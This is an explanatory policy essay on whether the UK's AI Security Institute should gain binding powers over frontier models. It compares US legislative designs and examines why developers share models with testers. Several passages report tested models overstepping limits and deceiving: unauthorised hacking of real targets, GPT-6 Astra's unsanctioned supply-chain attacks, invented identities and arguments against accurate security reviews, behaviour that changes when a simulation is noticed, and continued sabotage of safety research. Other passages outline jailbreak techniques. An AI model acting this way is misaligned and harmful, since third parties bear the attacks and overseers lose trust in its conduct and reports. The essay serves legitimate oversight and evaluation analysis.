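The Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July committed the new government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those companies. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come within the next year. It would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but don't run day to day.

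Kyle promised binding agreements, which would have given AISI a right to the access that developers had already offered, and arm's-length status, which would have given it some protection from ministers. Neither would have let AISI rule on whether a model was too dangerous to release, so it would have remained an adviser even if Kyle had delivered both in full. People who call for a "statutory footing" and people who call for a power to block launches are often treated as allies, but the government could put AISI on a statutory footing without giving it that power.

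The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper warned that enforcement would be the hard part of any bill, because of geopolitics and because developers know so much more about their models than governments do. It also said that the institute's wider list of reforms didn't all need to go into the first bill.

The first bill didn't come within the year. In August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on one, according to MLex. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister pointed them to a "regulation for growth Bill", whose stated purpose was to help the economy seize the opportunities of AI, according to Westminster Brief. In a Lords exchange about superintelligent AI, a minister declined to speculate about future legislation and offered only to keep peers informed "should and when" a consultation came, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

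Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were presenting Britain as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day and promised to publish it. He called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who asked the question, added that his committee's report on AI safety had set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier.

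Burnham's main proposal was that countries should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has said he will put AI at the centre of Britain's aims for the G20 in 2027, and *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) describes him as wanting Britain "in the driving seat". More than two years after the manifesto, the government seems to have settled on a principle but not on a bill to regulate the most powerful models.

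The letter is also a little evidence for the other side. AISI had no power to compel anyone, yet the prime minister read its warning out in Parliament within a day, which suggests that an adviser can have some influence without binding powers. But AISI was warning about the direction of the whole industry, which is easier for a government to take up in public than a complaint about one company's product in the week before its launch.

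### Splitting the tester from the judge

Suppose Parliament gave a new body the power to make binding judgements and left AISI as it is. Kestrel's developer might then go through a process like the following.

Before Kestrel exists, Parliament or a regulator sets the threshold, which might be five successes in ten attempts at a specified kind of break-in. AISI tests the model and gives the developer a full report with enough detail to fix the weaknesses. It sends the judge a shorter document containing the score, an outline of the method and the testers' confidence in the result. The developer can reply to the judge, dispute the score or offer a new safeguard. The judge then compares the evidence with the threshold and rules. If the developer appeals, a court can examine the test questions in private, so AISI doesn't have to publish them, which would make them useless for future tests.

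A separate judge is attractive because it doesn't depend on the developer for access. It hasn't negotiated for an extra week of testing and won't need to ask for the spring model. AISI wouldn't have to defend its own ruling, so it could admit more freely that a test had gone wrong. Fixing the threshold in advance also protects AISI from pressure, because a developer gains nothing by persuading the testers to call six out of ten "moderate" if the law already counts that result as over the threshold.

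The Tony Blair Institute's proposal, in which an independent adviser works alongside regulators who hold the powers, is a loose version of this arrangement. The current system is also one in a way, since AISI may pass findings to regulators, but no British regulator has the power to hold back a model.

### Would developers care who signs the ruling?

One objection is that if AISI has to send every bad result to the judge, Kestrel's developer has as much reason to withhold the model from AISI as it would if AISI made the ruling itself.

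The participation condition supports this. In the invented example, sharing cost the developer 4 plus a one-in-ten chance of losing 200, against benefits worth 15. Nothing in that sum depends on whose name is on the ruling. Separation helps only if it changes one of the numbers, and it could do so in several ways:

| Change to the original example | Cost of sharing | Does sharing pay, for a benefit of 15? |
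|---|---|---|
| A different body signs, and nothing else changes | 4 + 0.10 × 200 = 24 | No |
| The judge acts on only half of the bad findings | 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 14 | Yes, narrowly |
| Orders expire quickly, which halves the loss | 4 + 0.10 × 100 = 14 | Yes, narrowly |
| The judge has its own inspectors, who would usually find the problem anyway | 4 + (0.10 − 0.08) × 200 = 8 | Yes |
| The tester may not tell the judge anything | 4 + 0 × 200 = 4 | Yes, easily |

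A government could make the changes in the second and third rows by writing a higher bar or shorter orders into AISI's own powers, without creating a second body. They are arguments for a careful judge, whether that is AISI or a separate body.

The last two rows do need separation, but of information as well as of institutions. In the fourth row, the law obliges the developer to admit inspectors who report to the judge. Voluntary testing by AISI then adds only a little to the risk of a ruling, and the developer may welcome it as a way of finding problems before the inspectors do. In the last row, AISI keeps its findings from the judge altogether. (American aviation has something like this, with a separate agency that receives pilots' confidential safety reports.)

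A complete barrier would be hard to defend in public. AISI would know that Kestrel could break into companies, but the law would forbid it to tell the one body that could stop the launch. If an attacker later used Kestrel against a hospital, ministers would have to justify that arrangement to Parliament. An exception for the gravest dangers is the natural compromise, but those findings would hurt a developer most, so developers would regain much of their original reason to withhold access.

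Developers would also have to believe in the barrier. CAISI and the bureau that runs American export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, and a Commerce secretary rewrote CAISI's mandate by announcement in 2025. A developer's lawyers might reasonably give little weight to a promise that the two would never share information. A statute would be more convincing because it could make it an offence for testers to pass on findings without permission. A statute might protect voluntary access in this way, but the British debate gives that possibility much less attention than the fear that a statute would endanger access.

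### Three American designs

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require the developers of the most advanced systems to take part. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). A developer that refused could not lawfully deploy its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

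The bill would make access mandatory, but test results would not be binding in the initial programme. A developer that takes part and supplies what the department asks for could deploy its system even if the tests went badly. The department would report its findings and give Congress a plan for permanent oversight. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of one in which the tester can issue rulings but depends on voluntary access.

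The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, separates the tester from the judge. The tester would be a private "independent verification organisation" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each of the very largest developers would have to retain one and let it see unredacted records at any time, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the tester concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

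The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

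These rules make adverse rulings rarer and shorter than they would be under a simple power to block. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, through specified routes such as a cyberattack. Kestrel's six successes out of ten would not be enough on their own. The verifier would also have to think that the danger was present or impending, and it might not if the safeguards were good. The bill would also limit the government, because federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through the bill's emergency orders.

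Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would help set the line by publishing the risk thresholds they use, within minimum requirements that the under secretary would write. That gives a developer some room to set a line that its next model won't cross.

The bill includes a clever but incomplete safeguard against capture. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but it would have a defence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A cautious verifier would therefore put its worries in writing. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, as companies choose their auditors, and a verifier known for being strict might struggle to find clients. The bill's drafters seem to have seen this risk, since Congress's audit office would have to report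 every year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

The summary gives CAISI no role in this. In principle, CAISI could remain a voluntary adviser while licensed verifiers supplied the evidence for rulings, much as in the fourth row of the table above. But developers might not bother with a voluntary tester on top of a compulsory one. CAISI would have to offer something the verifiers couldn't, such as secret information about threats.

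The third design comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test models for biological, cyber and national security dangers and for the risk of losing control of them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that under this design the government could block a release or even an internal training run. Outside evaluators, modelled on bank examiners, would also work inside the companies with access like an employee's.

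Amodei prefers having a qualified agency hold back models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards to capping the computing power that companies use. He also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh thinks this is close to a licence to train a model, and calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Is access compelled? |
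|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Nobody rules on the results; developers that take part may deploy | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for the very largest developers |
| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or third parties they license | A government agency | Yes, including evaluators inside the company |

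All three compel access, so none would let a tester issue binding rulings while access stayed voluntary. The two that provide for rulings allow somebody other than the tester to make them. Their drafters may have had other reasons for these choices, but they are consistent with the claim that voluntary access and binding rulings are incompatible.

### Why a developer might ask for binding rules

Anthropic supported giving the government power to block models, including its own, before Amodei's November plan. That seems odd for a developer, especially one that has reportedly withheld a model from AISI. Anthropic's June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials "block or deter" the release of any model that carried a serious danger of catastrophe, while warning against heavy-handed powers. Fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue,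 Quartz (2026) reported.

Competition is part of the explanation. A developer that volunteers for a binding test takes a risk that its rivals can avoid by not volunteering. A law requiring every developer to take the test would remove this disadvantage of cooperating. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A bad ruling could still hurt a developer under such a law, since customers could move to a rival whose model had passed.

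In Amodei's plan, at least one leading developer, Anthropic, says it would accept binding judgements under a general law. Without such a law, Anthropic might still stop volunteering models to a tester that could rule against it if its rivals didn't volunteer theirs.

Developers also disagree about binding powers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would make CAISI the main federal institution for advanced AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. In late November OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but Parekh notes that they proposed no government role or means of enforcement.

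David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use rules to keep out small ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In September he had said it was up to developers to make their technology safe, and had said of the wider alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

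Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $4 million test would take 80% of the revenue of a company that brings in $5 million, but only 0.04% for one that brings in $10 billion. But a law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and officials could raise those thresholds by regulation. Even so, a startup that adapted a very large open model might still have to publish reports about it, because the bill counts a model's original training together with later modifications. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

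Sacks and AISI's critics worry about nearly opposite kinds of capture. The critics fear that a tester without powers will go easy on developers to keep its access, while Sacks fears that developers will help design a powerful regulator and then benefit from it. Giving testers binding powers might solve the first problem but worsen the second, because a company has much more to gain from influencing a tester that can block models.

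Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, shares some of that suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that competition can drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He sees this as a reason to take power away from people like Amodei rather than let the industry regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws, which the FRONTIER Act would largely prevent, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

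Another argument for formal powers is that governments may otherwise use informal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that by August 2026 the Trump administration was "regularly preventing" releases of advanced models on unspecified criteria. A developer in that position already faces adverse decisions with no published threshold, no deadline and no hearing, so it might prefer binding judgements made under published rules.

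Binding powers have a poor record in American legislatures so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. At the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had a voluntary accord between the developers and the White House but no new law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. It would still need the signature of President Trump, whose adviser has dismissed Amodei's plan.

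## Why developers share models with government testers

Supporters and opponents of binding rulings both make assumptions about why developers share their models now. In March 2025 Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, told a standards conference that no regulation obliged developers to hand over unreleased models, so they were doing it because they wanted to know about any dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Ilott needed those developers' goodwill, so he was unlikely to offer a less flattering explanation.

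Ilott's explanation concerns B in the participation condition, which is the value of the testing to the developer. If Ilott was right, developers have a reason to share models whether or not the findings are harmless, but a large enough loss from a ruling could still outweigh it.

### What developers get from the tests

In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one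 business day.

AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began in May 2025, continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. An article from the think tank CEPA claims that these weaknesses would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI itself describes changes to its product, policy enforcement and filter training, but doesn't claim to have dealt with everything by launch day. It also points out that AISI had advantages no real attacker would have, such as accounts exempt from OpenAI's system for banning misusers.

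Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has similar examples. In one, government testers got past a filter by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic then patched the weakness.

Developers can do ordinary testing without a government. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of tests in three other campaigns, and Anthropic uses public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Both companies single out national security expertise as what governments add. Anthropic, for example, worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, which it now uses on conversations with its Claude models. A private company would struggle to build such a filter alone because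 much of the necessary information is secret.

The effort developers put into the testing is also evidence that they value the results. OpenAI staff met with AISI staff about once a week and built special configurations for AISI's tests, and Anthropic was in daily contact with the government teams at critical times. A company that only wanted to say the government had tested its model could have done much less.

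These accounts call for slight caution, because the two companies published them on the same day, chose which flaws to describe, and had no reason to mention advice they had ignored. But they are enough to refute the blanket claim that nothing follows from the findings, since OpenAI changed a product within a day. Developers have mostly avoided having anyone else decide what to do about the findings.

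The testers describe the arrangement similarly. NIST wrote that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers", which sounds more like the work of a consultant than an inspector. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. These purposes are easy to reconcile as long as governments do little with the information.

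### A good name with customers and governments

OpenAI also has commercial reasons, and is fairly open about them. It lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with the two institutes, and says that outside analysis builds trust in its systems. Anthropic cites testing by both institutes on its page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. These benefits are part of S, the standing a developer gains by cooperating.

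Outsiders suspected this motive early on. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI offered the US institute early access to a new model, after closing a team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI and losing some prominent staff. Dataconomy (2024) interpreted the offer as a response to the criticism that followed the closure and departures. Schwartz, in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety*, thought that a government "stamp of approval" would help with trust and that OpenAI wouldn't want a rival to get one first. Both explanations were guesses, though OpenAI's later remarks about trust and adoption support them.

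Under the current system, a developer gains most of this standing just by taking part. AISI doesn't pass or fail models, so a company can truthfully advertise that government experts tested its model, whatever they found. If rulings were binding, a developer that failed would lose standing and miss its launch date. One that passed could advertise that result, which is a stronger claim than having been tested.

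In the earlier invented example, sharing brought benefits of 15 and, once rulings were binding, expected losses of 24. If a formal pass is worth an extra 12 and the developer has a 90% chance of getting one, the expected benefits rise by 10.8 to 25.8, which is more than the losses. A developer confident in its model might therefore welcome binding rulings, and those that declined to share would tend to be the ones with the most to fear from them. That would be bad for safety even if most developers kept cooperating. AISI might also refuse to issue formal passes, given its doubts about certifying models as safe.

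### Keeping stricter rules away

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI action plan, OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily gave their models to the federal government for testing should get relief from state AI laws in return.

OpenAI seems to have been asking for regulatory relief in exchange for something it was willing to do anyway, which makes this weaker evidence that developers share models to avoid regulation. Seven months earlier, it had agreed to share its models with the US institute without any such relief, and it kept working with the institute that summer. In a later post, OpenAI was still arguing for a single national regime in which the federal government would lead the testing, and it acknowledged that several states had already passed laws.

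The proposal is more useful as a hint about what might persuade developers to cooperate with a tester that could judge dangerous capabilities. Suppose that state laws would cost a developer 20, and that only developers that shared their models were exempt. Refusing to share would then cost 20 more than it does now, which would raise B + S + R from 15 to 35, well above the 24 that sharing costs under binding rulings. In principle, a government could therefore let a tester judge models without losing access to them or forcing anyone to share, but the public would lose the protection of the state laws.

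A better test of this motive came in 2025, when the threat of regulation receded. President Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI, and the promised British bill was being delayed. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing models mainly to hold off national laws, they now had less reason to do so. Instead, they gave both institutes deep access that summer. This suggests that fear of regulation wasn't their main reason for sharing, although the evidence isn't conclusive because state laws were still a threat.

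The threat of federal rules returned in 2026. Axios noted that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI became public on 5 May, one day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Under pre-clearance, a developer would need the government's approval before a release. The three companies may have signed to avoid such a rule, but the timing alone does not show that.

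The reports themselves can't have caused the agreements, because three large companies don't negotiate with a government and sign overnight. The plan could have influenced the companies if they heard about it privately weeks earlier. Officials might also have chosen the announcement date for their own reasons. Or alarm about the latest models could have led to both the agreements and the talk of pre-clearance, since in April AISI had published its results on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

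Microsoft also signed with AISI on 5 May, and Google DeepMind had made its British agreement the previous December. Britain had no plan comparable to American pre-clearance, so the American threat probably wasn't the whole explanation for either company. Dated drafts would be much better evidence of the threat's influence than the date of the announcement. If the parties had settled the main terms before anyone in the White House raised pre-clearance, the threat can't have mattered much.

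### Did access survive bad news?

If developers shared models only because the findings were harmless to them, they should have started withdrawing access once AISI published findings that hurt them. AISI has now published such findings several times, although some alarming results hurt developers less than they seem to, since a report that a model is very powerful can help to sell it. Mythos Preview, for example, was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release, so AISI was in effect confirming its claim.

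A model that attacks people it wasn't asked to attack is much harder to advertise. When AISI disclosed the 19 unauthorised actions in August 2026, it named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Axios named both companies in its headline, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the test configurations did not reflect ordinary deployment. It still let AISI test its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, before release, again with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

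AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack on targets outside the task, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol had done the same in 6.3% of runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Astra invented people to submit its code, and in some runs it argued against accurate security reviews.

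When AISI stated more plainly what was out of bounds, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. AISI also warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it had noticed the simulation. AISI still published the results on 28 September as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Futurum Group's analysis of the launch, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, had already mentioned the main finding.

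OpenAI kept cooperating after that as well. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, which requires the developer's help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The publication date doesn't show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did, so the tests are stronger evidence of deep access than of early access. Even so, OpenAI had now seen two damaging reports in two months and was still letting AISI test its models without safeguards.

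### Why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's conduct fits the premise better, at least at first sight. Its model took 17 unauthorised actions, most of those in the August report. Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. The developer whose model took two unauthorised actions did not withhold its next model.

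Anthropic hasn't explained the decision publicly, and there are at least two other explanations. One is that AISI's tests had become riskier for developers. The August incident happened in AISI's testing environment and involved real targets, so Anthropic had grounds to worry about the next test as well as the next report. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The added risk raises c, the cost of sharing, in the participation condition, and would have done so even if AISI had kept the incident private. On 1 October AISI described recent changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

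The other explanation is pressure from Washington. In late September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This account fits Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company said that only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

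On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan.

American pressure seems the best of these explanations, but it doesn't by itself account for AISI testing GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. AISI had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected American organisations after a US review. Perhaps American testers had finished with those two models but not with Mythos 5.1.

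It is harder to show that Anthropic resented the August report. The company published its own test, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It probably would not have done so if it were desperate to hide such findings. It also gave comparable American organisations access to the model, although those arrangements don't provide for public reporting, so the findings would have been less likely to embarrass it.

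The Next Web suggested a sensible test: whether Anthropic's next frontier model reaches AISI before release. Permission from Washington doesn't oblige Anthropic to send it. On 23 October AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, so it hasn't tried to win Anthropic back by keeping quiet.

### How far tolerance of bad publicity goes

OpenAI's conduct contradicts the strictest version of the premise, that developers share models only because sharing has no unpleasant consequences. It is much weaker evidence that developers would keep sharing if testers' rulings were binding, because a blocked launch would probably hurt a developer far more than embarrassment does.

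In the invented example, the developer gains 15 from sharing and spends 4 on it, so sharing is worthwhile as long as the expected loss from an adverse finding stays below 11. If a bad report would lose the developer 5 and has a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss is 2.5, and the developer shares. A 10% chance of a ruling that would lose it 200 raises the expected loss to 20, which is too much. A developer with these numbers would act as OpenAI has, but would stop sharing once AISI could block a release. Finding out whether OpenAI is in that position would require observing how it acts when it faces a larger loss.

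Developers' statements about binding rules are a poor substitute for this. Anthropic called in June 2026 for officials to have the power to block dangerous models, and its chief executive repeated the call in November. Also in June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a US government directive restricted access to the company's latest models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive partly to a disagreement over a perceived flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic supported a blocking power in general but did not share the government's view of Anthropic's own model.

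Anthropic wasn't necessarily being hypocritical, since a developer can support binding rules and still dispute a decision against it. It had asked for a power with limits and a defined procedure, which is different from an export restriction. But a developer that supports binding rules will probably think its own model complies with them, and it knows more about that model than the tester does.

Better evidence would come from a developer sharing a model that it expects to do badly. OpenAI came close to this with Astra. In August 2026 it announced a pause on internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stronger security requirements, because it was worried about the model's cyber abilities. It also promised to have government agencies test the model. AISI received Astra without its filters and found the behaviour that OpenAI might have feared. But OpenAI knew when it shared the model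 that AISI had no power to stop the launch.

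## How much voluntary access has delivered

How much AISI could lose by judging models depends on how much access it has had. Politico reported that AISI had very little in the spring of 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of that report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with AISI before release, and only Google DeepMind had done so.

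Anthropic had recently released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

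The companies probably had not broken a promise. The government had announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with the institute, but they had signed nothing at Bletchley that obliged them to hand over a model. The report may also have been too harsh. According to secondhand accounts from the time, people at AISI and at one of the companies privately called it wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early. If Politico was right about Claude 3, though, the Financial Times was wrong to report in 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer launched without AISI testing it.

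### Better access in 2025, and an argument about Gemini

Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. That total includes tests done both before and after release, so it doesn't show how often developers shared a model early.

The same problem came up that year with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which launched in March, weeks before Google published its safety report. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Developers there had promised to be open about any role government institutes played in their testing. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping those commitments and that AISI was among the outsiders who had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not make clear whether AISI had received the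 model before the public did.

Anthropic described its arrangements in much more detail. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it gave AISI and CAISI versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They could also see the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each message, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to getting through. Anthropic also shared details of how the safeguards worked and a record of known weaknesses.

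With this help the testers found several jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Some hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless on their own. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak, one that works on most or all harmful requests of a given kind. Anthropic patched some of these flaws and redesigned its safeguards in response to another.

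This is probably the deepest access that any developer has described in public, and it improved the safeguards. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims more broadly that developers use the findings from AISI's testing to strengthen their safeguards. By 2026, outsiders could check that claim against system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models.

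### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI couldn't check

Charlie Maynard relied on two of these system cards when he told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that AISI's testing was insufficient. He said that AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and that its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results from a compressed window. Narayan disputed the conclusion. He told Maynard that AISI had done a "pretty full set of evaluations", pointed to the developers' own safety documents, and offered to send the committee more detail.

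Maynard was right about GPT-5.5, but only about its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), AISI and CAISI each received a version representative of the planned launch model and another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts mainly used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused. They found GPT-5.5 marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. CAISI also tested the model's biological abilities.

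AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model it had tested on its hardest set of short hacking tasks, with each model given five tries per task. GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlapped. It also completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The detail of these results supports Narayan's position.

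The test of the safeguards went less well. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it sent AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't tell whether the final safeguards worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI gives the same account.

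OpenAI launched the model anyway. It had other evidence for its final safeguards, which blocked every serious jailbreak that it had verified from separate campaigns by outside testers. But that doesn't show that the safeguards would have stopped AISI's.

Voluntary access therefore gave OpenAI an important warning, which led it to make changes, but the public got no independent confirmation that the changes worked. The fault may well have been an innocent mistake. A tester with power over the launch could have insisted on a working version, but AISI could only report that it hadn't received one.

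### Mythos 5 had a fuller test than Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Maynard treated them as one case, but AISI tested them differently.

AISI received early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which are copies saved during training. It tested them on its short hacking tasks and three simulated networks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model completed the 32-step company attack in six of ten attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 on a harder network with basic defences, and made little progress in a simulated industrial plant. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

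AISI also tested whether the model would continue a plan to undermine AI safety research after researchers had planted the first steps. It considered it noteworthy that Mythos 5 continued the sabotage at an increased rate, but warned that models can tell such tests from real use. None of this resembles a hurried check, so Maynard was wrong to extend his complaint to Mythos 5.

He was right about Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. AISI received the final launch version, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days they had extended it to longer tasks, where the model would sometimes take several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long attack, but they were still modifying the jailbreak and thought it might succeed. AISI called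 these interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic doesn't say how long that window was. AISI's 2024 guide to its methods allowed one to two weeks for tests in which staff devise new ways around safeguards, so a few days would be short by AISI's own standard. Anthropic was only partly responsible for the difficulty, since AISI also had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks of this kind. AISI warned against treating the time it had spent as a measure of how strong the safeguards were, so the six hours it took to break GPT-5.5 completely don't show that Fable 5 was safer.

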